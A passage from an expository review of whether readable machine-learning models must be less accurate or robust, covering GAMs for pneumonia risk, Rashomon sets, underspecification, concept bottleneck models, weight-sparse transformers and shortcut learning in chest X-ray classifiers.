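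Another method in the project learned explicit rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk. In Pearl's terms, the rule is a correct association that fails under intervention.

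The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma was protective. They knew how to repair that fault, for example by retraining the networks without patients who had asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have appeared to be at low risk because they had received prompt treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

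Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 columns. They used a **generalised additive model** (GAM), which computes a score by adding up one curve per column:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A fixed function then turns the score into a probability. Anyone can plot the curve for age and see how the risk changes from one age to the next. A variant called GA2M adds terms for selected pairs of columns, and people can view each term as a heat map. The opaque models in the comparison, random forests and boosted trees, combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow them all. The researchers also tried every method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

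| Model | Readable | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include a neural network, but in the 1990s the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them about level with the GA2M. Plain logistic regression came last at predicting both death and return, so a very tight limit on a model's form can reduce accuracy even if a looser one doesn't.

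The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers risk. It would have sent patients with asthma home as readily as the old networks until somebody looked at the asthma graph and deleted or redrew it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the graphs also showed a suspicious drop in risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, presumably because these patients got care sooner. The rule-learning system of the 1990s had missed this pattern, and the neural network had probably learned it without anyone knowing.

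This is a clear example of the inspection claim. The readable model began with the same fault as the opaque one, and people removed it only because they had read the model. A test on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault, because the patients with asthma in that group had also been in intensive care. Deleting the rule may even lower the model's score on such a test. The repair also depended on the readers knowing that asthma is dangerous, which made them suspicious of the rule. They could have missed a false pattern that sounded medically sensible.

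### Noise and the Rashomon set

Rudin and her colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect simple, accurate models for many tables. It starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the **Rashomon set** as all the models f in a given class that satisfy

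error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy one is willing to ignore. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to the set.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return, using two yes-or-no columns, "over 75" and "lives alone". Of its patients, 40% fit neither description, 30% are over 75 but don't live alone, 10% live alone but aren't over 75, and 20% fit both. A rule predicts yes or no for each of these four groups, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Suppose the patients who return are exactly those who are over 75, live alone, or both.

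The rule "over 75 or lives alone" is then always right, while the simpler rule "over 75" is right for 90% of patients. If the hospital ignores differences of up to 5 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains only the best rule. Now suppose that chance events, such as a fall or a helpful neighbour, reverse the outcome for 40% of patients in every group. The best rule is then right 60% of the time and the simpler one 58%. The set now contains three rules, including the simpler one. Noise has made both rules less accurate, but it has also narrowed the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 2.

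With few records, the simpler rule may be the better choice. Among 100 patients, only about ten would live alone and be 75 or younger. Each has a 60% chance of returning, so in about one such sample in six, most of the ten will not return. An analyst who fitted all four groups separately would then wrongly conclude that patients in this group usually don't return.

Semenova and colleagues describe a similar process by which noise leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable, so complicated models fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new rows. Analysts notice this when they test on held-back rows, and switch to a simpler class of model. A larger fraction of the models in that class performs nearly as well as the best one, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will be accurate enough. The researchers measured this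 fraction for decision trees on 14 datasets and for linear models on six, and found that it shrank as the models became more complex. When they reversed some of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees increased on average.

A large Rashomon ratio means that a large share of the simple models considered perform nearly as well as the best of them, but all of them could still be worse than a neural network. To find out, the analyst has to test both kinds of model on held-back rows, and the result may differ from one dataset to the next. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from theorems.

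*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that the argument requires enough noise and a simpler class of models that can approximate the more complex one well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) contrasts this with labels that a complicated function generates without any noise. Sums on the 113-hour clock are such a case for a decision tree, because every answer is exact and a tree with a handful of branches would get almost all of them wrong. Arrests and deaths are noisy, so the argument fits the cases in which Rudin found no trade-off. It gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one on photographs of cats and dogs, where people seldom disagree about the label.

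### Models that tie on one dataset and differ on the next

The third rule in the hospital's Rashomon set is "over 75 or lives alone, but not both". The rule makes no sense, yet its accuracy of 56% is within 4 points of the best. Suppose the hospital shares its rules with another hospital near a university, where 50% of patients live alone and are not over 75, 10% are over 75 and do not live alone, 10% are both, and 30% are neither.

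| Rule | First hospital, without chance events | First hospital, with chance events | University hospital, with chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 or lives alone | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Over 75 | 90% | 58% | 50% |
| One or the other, but not both | 80% | 56% | 58% |

At the university hospital, the simplest of the three rules does no better than a coin toss, and the absurd rule is nearly the best. If most patients were both old and alone, the absurd rule would do worse than a coin toss. No one could have predicted either outcome from the scores at the first hospital.

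D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in systems of realistic size in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. To test whether such models are interchangeable, they trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random numbers at the start. Networks that tied on ordinary tests could differ considerably under shift. For example, networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease differed more when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

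Rudin's hope and D'Amour's warning both follow from there being many models that perform almost equally well. If there are enough of them, one is probably readable, and some will probably disagree about unfamiliar data. Neither argument gives a reason to think the readable model will be right when they disagree.

Readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook epidemic model of three short equations. Early in an outbreak, an infected person infects β others per day and remains infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine the difference between β and 1/D but not the two values. For example, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. The two versions predict similar case counts for weeks, but at the peak about 15% of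 the population is infected at once in the first and about 1.5% in the second.

Anyone who can follow the equations can read both versions, but the case counts are not enough to choose between them. A doctor who knew how long patients remain infectious could choose immediately. Readability helps here by showing which fact is missing, but someone still has to provide it.

### Large comparisons on familiar data

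Caruana's team had helped to develop the GA2M, and researchers who introduce a method may compare it with others in ways that favour it, often unintentionally. Broader comparisons reduce this problem but rarely remove it. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables, in 68,500 runs. One of the team, Mathias Kraus, had also helped to create a leading GAM. The team concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This rules out the idea that only opaque models can be highly accurate, but readable models could still be slightly less accurate on average.

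The review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled 143 papers that had compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on tables with more rows and more columns, although their lead narrowed over time. These results support a mild version of the claimed trade-off between readability and accuracy. With enough data, a network can learn complicated patterns that an additive model cannot express.

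The absurd hospital rule is one such pattern. A plain GAM cannot express "one or the other, but not both", because it adds the effect of living alone to the effect of age and cannot make either depend on the other. A GA2M can, with a pair term. But even a GA2M could not predict whether a lamp is on if any of three switches can turn it on or off, because the positions of two switches are no help without the third. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many columns dominate, but remain competitive with networks on tables, especially small ones. The paper adds that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables, so comparing readable models with neural networks alone may make the readable models look better than they are.

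A readable model can also lose because nobody has found the best one. Older tree algorithms, Rudin complains, might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS avoids this by minimising

fraction of rows misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long even for a fairly small table, but CORELS can prove that most lists cannot be the best and skip them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

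*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables, in more than 700,000 training runs. Methods that aim for very compact models took significantly longer to train, so computing time is one drawback of readability. A modern kind of GAM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting rows into two classes. An analyst who tries only one readable method may therefore mistake its weakness for a weakness of readable methods in general.

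One of the 16 methods is k-nearest neighbours, which stores the training rows and predicts a new case from the most similar ones. This is very nearly the "fuzzy" hashtable that Saba offered as the model of a system that cannot explain itself. Billa and colleagues, however, count k-nearest neighbours as readable because anyone can follow the procedure. Look-up therefore isn't especially opaque, though it may generalise badly.

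### Are readable models more robust on tables?

If opacity and brittleness share a cause, then among models with equal scores on familiar tables, the readable ones' scores should drop less on shifted tables. Hardly anyone has tested this. Billa and colleagues tested their models on rows that differed systematically from the training data, but included no opaque models for comparison. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes TableShift's 15 tasks as focused mainly on deep learning and general robustness methods, and says that whether interpretable models generalise differently under shift "remains largely unanswered".

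Researchers have most of what they need for a direct test. Semenova and colleagues used software that can list every near-best decision tree up to a certain size. Researchers could use it to list these trees for one hospital's table, add opaque models with the same accuracy, and test all the models on a second hospital's patients.

Readable models may not all do better on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a lender trains models on borrowers who earn up to £100,000 and then receives an application from someone who earns £200,000. A linear model extends its straight line and assigns a much larger effect to the higher income. A decision tree puts the applicant in its top income bracket, as it would someone who earns £100,000. Both models are easy to read, but they extrapolate differently. Boosted trees are opaque, but their predictions level off in the same way as the single tree's. In this example,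 how a model extrapolates depends on its form and has little to do with its readability.

### How much work the columns do

A model can have a readable form and still be too large for anyone to read in full. The pneumonia GA2M has 56 terms, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon. The table for returning patients has thousands of columns, and few people would study thousands of graphs, although they could look at the handful that contributed most to one patient's score. There is also no common scale for comparing the readability of 56 graphs with that of 200 rules. Billa and colleagues use the size of a tree or the number of terms as a stand-in, and accept that this does not allow fair comparisons between different kinds of model. Without a common scale, nobody can say precisely how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in readability.

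Much of a table's readability also comes from the people who made its columns. The pneumonia data include "lung collapse" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), both findings from chest X-rays. Before a model received the table, somebody had turned the picture into medical terms, perhaps without being able to say exactly how. A GAM that started from the X-ray itself would have one curve for the brightness of each pixel. Every curve would be easy to plot, but the model would be useless, because a collapsed lung covers different pixels in each patient's picture. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, although she argues that designers can build some forms of readability into image networks without losing accuracy.

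## Neural networks built to be readable, and what that costs them

Raw pictures and text lack meaningful columns like those in the pneumonia data, so a readable network has to form its own meaningful quantities. Designers have tried giving the network a list of concepts to predict, removing most of its connections, and limiting what each neuron responds to. All these restrictions have drawbacks, though sometimes the network needs more computing power rather than losing accuracy. The restrictions' effects on robustness are harder to predict.

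### Prediction through named concepts

The causal digit model that De Felice and colleagues built was a variant of the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As a formula, with X for the input, V for the named concepts and Y for the answer that a simpler second part computes from them:

P(Y, V | X) = P(Y | V) × P(V | X)

The first factor on the right does not contain X, so the picture can affect the answer only through the concepts. A person can also correct a concept the network got wrong. If it missed a bird's black wings, for example, an expert can change that entry, and the second part recomputes the species.

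Koh's team tried the design on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 species of bird, using 112 concepts for the birds, such as wing colour and beak shape. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models graded arthritis at least as accurately as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misclassified about 18% of the photographs and the bottleneck models 20% to 24%, depending on whether their two parts were trained together or separately. Some loss of accuracy is likely whenever the list of concepts leaves something out. If two gulls differ only in a feature nobody listed, their correct concept scores will be identical.

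The order reversed when the researchers changed the backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species had its own kind of scene in training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network now got about 63% wrong, and the bottleneck models about half. The results on the original photographs alone would have supported the trade-off claim.

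A likely reason is that many species have black wings, and in training these species appeared against many different scenes. The scene therefore predicted the species much better than it predicted "black wings". In the coloured-digit test, colour was closely tied to the concepts, and every model failed. So a bottleneck seems to help when a shortcut predicts the answer but not the concepts. The bottleneck models also had an advantage unrelated to readability, because they learned from 112 labels per bird as well as the species name.

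### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry information beyond the concept it is meant to measure. Researchers call this **leakage**. Suppose crows and ravens matched on every listed concept. The first part of the model could still give crows 0.90 for "black wings" and ravens 0.94, and the second part could learn to treat 0.94 as a sign of a raven. A person would read both scores as "almost certainly black" and would not see how the model had told the birds apart.

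In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the scores still helped to classify other digits as odd or even. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of the capacity to encode such extra information, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Leakage can also reintroduce a shortcut, because whether a score is 0.90 or 0.94 might depend on the background instead of the bird.

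Later designs narrow the accuracy gap partly by giving the second part more information. In 2022, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attached a long list of unlabelled numbers to each concept. De Felice and colleagues report that this makes the models as accurate as ordinary networks. But the extra numbers can encode any information, so the concept's name describes less of what the second part receives.

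The causal version has a similar weakness. It computes each concept as a weighted sum of its parents, which is easy to read, but other small networks set new weights for every picture. "Black wings" might count strongly for a species in one photograph and strongly against it in the next, and the reason would lie in an unlabelled network. The designers prove that their model can approximate any function, whatever causal diagram they give it. This helps to explain why it loses no accuracy, but it also means that a reader can predict little about the model's behaviour from the diagram alone.

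Some of the same researchers have since made a much broader claim. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They define interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and set three conditions:

- The model must use each concept as the user does.
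- Once the concepts are fixed, nothing else may change the answer.
- The rules must be short enough for the user to follow.

The second condition rules out leakage. The researchers report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. Other teams would need to repeat their comparison, using much larger models, to establish whether this holds for current chatbots. Even a model that met all three conditions could be brittle. A new background could not change the answer directly, but it could still make the network misjudge the concepts.

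### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

Nobody has a list of concepts for everything a language model does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI therefore restricted the network's connections and let it form its own concepts. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table of weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

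Each neuron in such a network has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up these scarce connections, which pushes training toward keeping the concept in one place.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could keep the loss at 0.15 or less when every other part was fixed at its average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The researchers then counted the connections in the circuit. As a check, they disabled only the circuit, and performance collapsed.

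The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

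*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### The price of sparse weights

Whether sparse weights involve a trade-off depends on whether the network can grow. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero without changing the total number, the circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. When they widened the network and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. Widening the network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer on average.

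Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. The graphics chips that run neural networks are fastest at multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights of a sparse model do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply full blocks manage about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The researchers think that better software would help but that sparse networks could never catch up completely.

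They had also not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge. In a later post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the cost "terrible" and says his team accepts the drawback of having to train new models in return for clean circuits.

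One way around this drawback is to use a sparse network to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Doing the same with a signal for the kind of line the code was on had a weaker effect.

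### A readable circuit with a predictable weakness

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the code so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw from this description how to make the circuit fail. The invented numbers below show why it fails, using a threshold of 0.07 and measuring length in tokens, the pieces into which the model divides code.

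| Code so far | Opening brackets | Length | Average | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
| A list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| A longer list inside a list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One bracket, wrong |
| A simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | Two brackets, wrong |

Both attacks worked on the full sparse model as well as on the isolated circuit. Making the list longer also worked on dense models of similar ability.

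This supports the inspection claim, because people predicted a failure by examining the network's internals and then confirmed it. It is also some evidence against the common-cause claim, because the sparse network is far more readable than the dense ones yet shares this weakness. Gao and colleagues did not compare robustness across many kinds of shift, so the result does not show that the two kinds of network fail equally often. But a clear circuit can evidently implement a poor rule, and the dense models seem to have learned a similar one here.

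### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

A small circuit is only useful if it describes what the full network does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. He then gave the search program a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 parts that scored over 95%. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts. The program had apparently assembled a circuit for a task that the network would not be expected to perform.

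A second test shows how such a circuit can mislead. In a sentence that begins "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to Leo. Drori had the program search for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. In those sentences, a circuit can find the right word by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. On sentences with two men or two women, the full network still gave the right word a probability of 81% on average, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the circuits the program found did follow that rule, and they got these sentences almost entirely wrong.

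Marcus's copying networks had the same problem with even numbers, but here the network had learned the right rule and the explanation generalised badly. Someone who trusted the circuit would have wrongly predicted that the network would fail.

In a comment on the post, another researcher suggests that this happens because the program has thousands of parts it can disable, so it can pick a combination whose side effects cancel out in exactly the way required. He recommends disabling parts at random, or letting an adversary choose which ones to disable, to expose circuits that depend on such coincidences.

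Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. He also disabled parts of the network by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is less open to his objection because it correctly predicted mistakes that the full network later made.

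### Few active neurons instead of few connections

A less demanding restriction limits how many neurons may be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, the restricted block in each layer has 8,192 neurons, and all but the eight most active output zero for any piece of text.

To score readability, the researchers had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to judge which of 20 other texts would activate it. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5, so the sparse model's average was about three and a half times as far above the guessing level. For 14 of 15 further predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced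 nearly all of the model's confidence, and the typical circuit had 12.

They also worked out how much width the restriction costs. Across 35 models, the prediction error was close to

error = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the layers in multiples of a basic size and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the error slightly, and to cancel this out the layers must become about 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times as wide. That sounds cheap, but it starts from a network that already has a limit of 64. The dense model with the same error as the main sparse model was only one-eighth as wide. So the full price of the readable neurons was about eight times as many of them, in a very small model that can write only simple stories.

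In one experiment that bears on the common-cause claim, the team trained dense layers to reproduce the outputs of the sparse ones. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and the copy was much harder to read. The team did not test robustness, but to the extent that the copy matched the original, the two networks would make the same mistakes. Rewriting a computation can therefore change its opacity without changing its brittleness, although an inexact copy might behave differently on unfamiliar text.

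### Neurons that respond to one class

Image researchers had experimented earlier with the neurons' meanings. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a neuron prefers one class of picture to the others:

selectivity = (average activity for its favourite class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

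Researchers had previously removed selective neurons from trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity in every layer except the output. A single number controlled the term's strength.

Penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points in a ResNet18 trained on small pictures from 200 classes. In another network with only ten classes, selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, even when the reward was small. The researchers also checked whether the networks had moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, and found that most of it was gone.

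This is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it first appears, because class selectivity is a poor measure of readability, even though neurons that stand for one class look easier to understand. A neuron that detects curves is easy to describe, but it would score low because it is useful for many classes. Cammarata's V-shape neuron, which responds to cats, cars and pool tables, might also score low. Rewarding selectivity in the early layers pushes a network to commit to a class before detecting the parts of the picture. The loss of accuracy may show that networks need features that several classes share, and such features can be readable.

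Later in 2020, the two researchers tested how selectivity affects robustness. Networks with less selective neurons were more robust to ordinary corruption such as noise and blur, but less robust to adversarial attacks. The researchers suggest that neurons in a less selective network take part more consistently from one picture to the next. This would give an attacker more neurons to manipulate at once, which random corruption can't exploit in the same way.

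### Training for features with a single meaning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Interpretability* that readable features improve robustness. They used a network trained on unlabelled pictures and obtained monosemantic (single-meaning) features in two ways. In the first, they forbade negative activity during training, which makes the features sparser. In the second, they passed the trained network's activity through a sparse autoencoder. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features and deliberately gave it wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on a task with 100 classes.

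| Features | All labels correct | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| No negative activity | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

A classifier can learn something even when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the mistakes are spread evenly over 99 other classes. A tenth of the boathouses still have the label "boathouse", while any one wrong label appears on fewer than one in a hundred of them.

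With correct labels, making the features readable barely reduced performance here, although the network without negative activity lost 1.7 points on a second set of pictures. With wrong labels, the readable features did much better. This differs slightly from robustness in the usual sense, since the faults are in the training labels and the test pictures are normal. In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained on clean pictures and added noise to the test pictures. The monosemantic features again did better, and their advantage grew with the noise.

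The advantage may come more from the restrictions than from the meanings. When the researchers retrained whole networks on only a tenth of the labelled pictures, the version without negative activity scored lower on the training pictures but up to 3.9 points higher on new ones. Any limit that stops a network from memorising its training data would be expected to have this effect. The researchers also tried a similar limit when retraining Llama 2, a language model, on new material. It kept the model's safety training from eroding on one dataset but made hardly any difference on another.

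In their toy model, a network with 20 dimensions has to identify the largest of 40 quantities. A monosemantic network, which gives each dimension to one quantity, has to ignore the other 20. A network that lets the quantities overlap keeps more information and does better on clean data, but it does worse when the labels or inputs are noisy. The researchers also analyse the smallest case, in which the network has to identify the larger of two quantities from one stored number. The overlapping version stores x₁ − x₂ and the monosemantic version stores only x₁. By their measure of how well the two classes separate, x₁ − x₂ is better when the labels are correct, and x₁ alone is better once a quarter or more of them are wrong.

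These results on noise seem to contradict those of Leavitt and Morcos, especially as the two teams used similar measures. Zhang and colleagues take the pictures that activate a feature and score it by the share that belong to the most common class among them, which is close to the class selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos measured.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Random noise or corruption | Adversarial attack |
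|---|---|---|---|
| Less class selectivity in all layers | Same or better, unless taken to extremes | Better | Worse |
| More class selectivity in all layers | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Monosemantic features for the classifier | About the same | Better | Not in the main tests |

Leavitt and Morcos imposed selectivity throughout the network, while Zhang and colleagues encouraged it mainly in the features that the classifier uses, which need to correspond to classes anyway. This difference may not fully explain the results, because Leavitt and Morcos found similar effects on accuracy when they applied their term only to the last three layers. The methods also differ in that a sparse autoencoder sets weak activity to zero, which could remove some noise regardless of what the features mean. An experiment that made features equally sparse but less tied to single classes could distinguish between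 these explanations.

### Do larger networks have more readable neurons?

In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger image networks and larger training sets did not make neurons easier for people to interpret. They showed each participant pictures that activated a neuron strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about nine networks. None of the modern networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), the 2014 network that contains the V-shape neuron, and some of the newest were harder. If good performance required clear concepts, the best networks should have been the easiest to read.

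Those nine networks differed in design and training as well as size, and the pattern can look different within a single design. Among the dense story-writing models, Korznikov and colleagues measured readability scores of 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667 as the layers became four and then 32 times as wide. The scores are rough, since each comes from 100 neurons, but they rose with width, which does not suggest that bigger models are harder to read. At the greatest width, limiting the number of active neurons raised the score to 0.866 but made the model worse at predicting text.

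Readability and ability can therefore appear to rise together across models of different widths but trade off among models of the same width. Gao and colleagues saw both patterns in their sparse transformers. Cammarata's preliminary audit also found more neurons with one main function in Qwen3-32B than in the smaller GPT-2 XL, but the two models differ in age, design and training data, so size may have little to do with the difference.

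## Systems in use: faults found by inspection, and attempts to repair them

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. He would steer for a few minutes while the network learned to match his movements to a camera's view, then let it steer by itself. When the vehicle came to a bridge, it swerved to one side, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*

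He had no list of rules to check because training had spread what the network learned across all its connections. He instead tested its responses to many different images until he found the cause. The network had been using the grass along the roadside to determine the road's direction, and that cue failed at the bridge.

This fits the inspection claim fairly well. Anyone who had read the rule "steer between the strips of grass" might have foreseen the problem with bridges before reaching one. But reading the rule would not have changed it, and the network would have kept swerving until somebody trained it differently. Pomerleau also worked out the rule without interpreting any of the network's weights, so opacity slowed the diagnosis but did not prevent it.

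### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Medical imaging provides more systematic evidence, because researchers can test a network on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and then on images from elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

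About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined X-rays. A network could easily learn to do the same, since networks trained to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from were right more than 99.9% of the time.

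Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates by choosing which pictures to include in training. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on familiar pictures. With a tenfold difference, it scored higher on familiar pictures but not in Indiana. The network's design was the same each time, and nobody could read it in either case. Changing the data therefore made the network more or less brittle without making it any less opaque.

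The COVID-19 pandemic produced more such failures. Several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent networks of this kind relied on differences unrelated to the disease, and failed in new hospitals. The teams' data made this very likely, because X-rays of infected and uninfected patients tended to come from different sources, so almost any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

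DeGrave and colleagues found the cues with tools for explaining networks. They mapped the pixels that most affected the answer. They also trained another network to redraw pictures of uninfected patients to look like those of infected ones, so they could see what it changed. The second method helps because pixel maps alone can mislead. The suspicious regions included text markers near the edge of the picture.

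They also argue that testing a network in another hospital is not enough, because a shortcut may work there too. Suppose both hospitals photograph their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network that had learned to recognise the machine would pass the test at the second hospital but fail at a third that used the machine for everyone. Inspecting what the network uses could reveal the fault when the test scores do not. This is probably the best reason to want readable networks even when test data are plentiful.

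Engineers can also look for shortcuts by checking the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains networks as "detectives" that each respond to one irrelevant property of a picture, such as sharpness or contrast, and then tests whether a detective can separate the COVID-19 pictures from the others. If it can, the property is available as a shortcut. The paper reports both kinds of shortcut in COVIDx, a popular public dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither kind in three datasets curated by medical professionals. An engineer could run this check before training a diagnostic network. But the check covers only cues that somebody has already thought of, and it cannot show whether a particular network relies on them.

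*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found few if any models fit for clinical use, and that a major reason was their reliance on shortcuts such as the patient's position or text on the image. The paper adds that more data do not necessarily help, which makes sense if the new data contain the same shortcuts.

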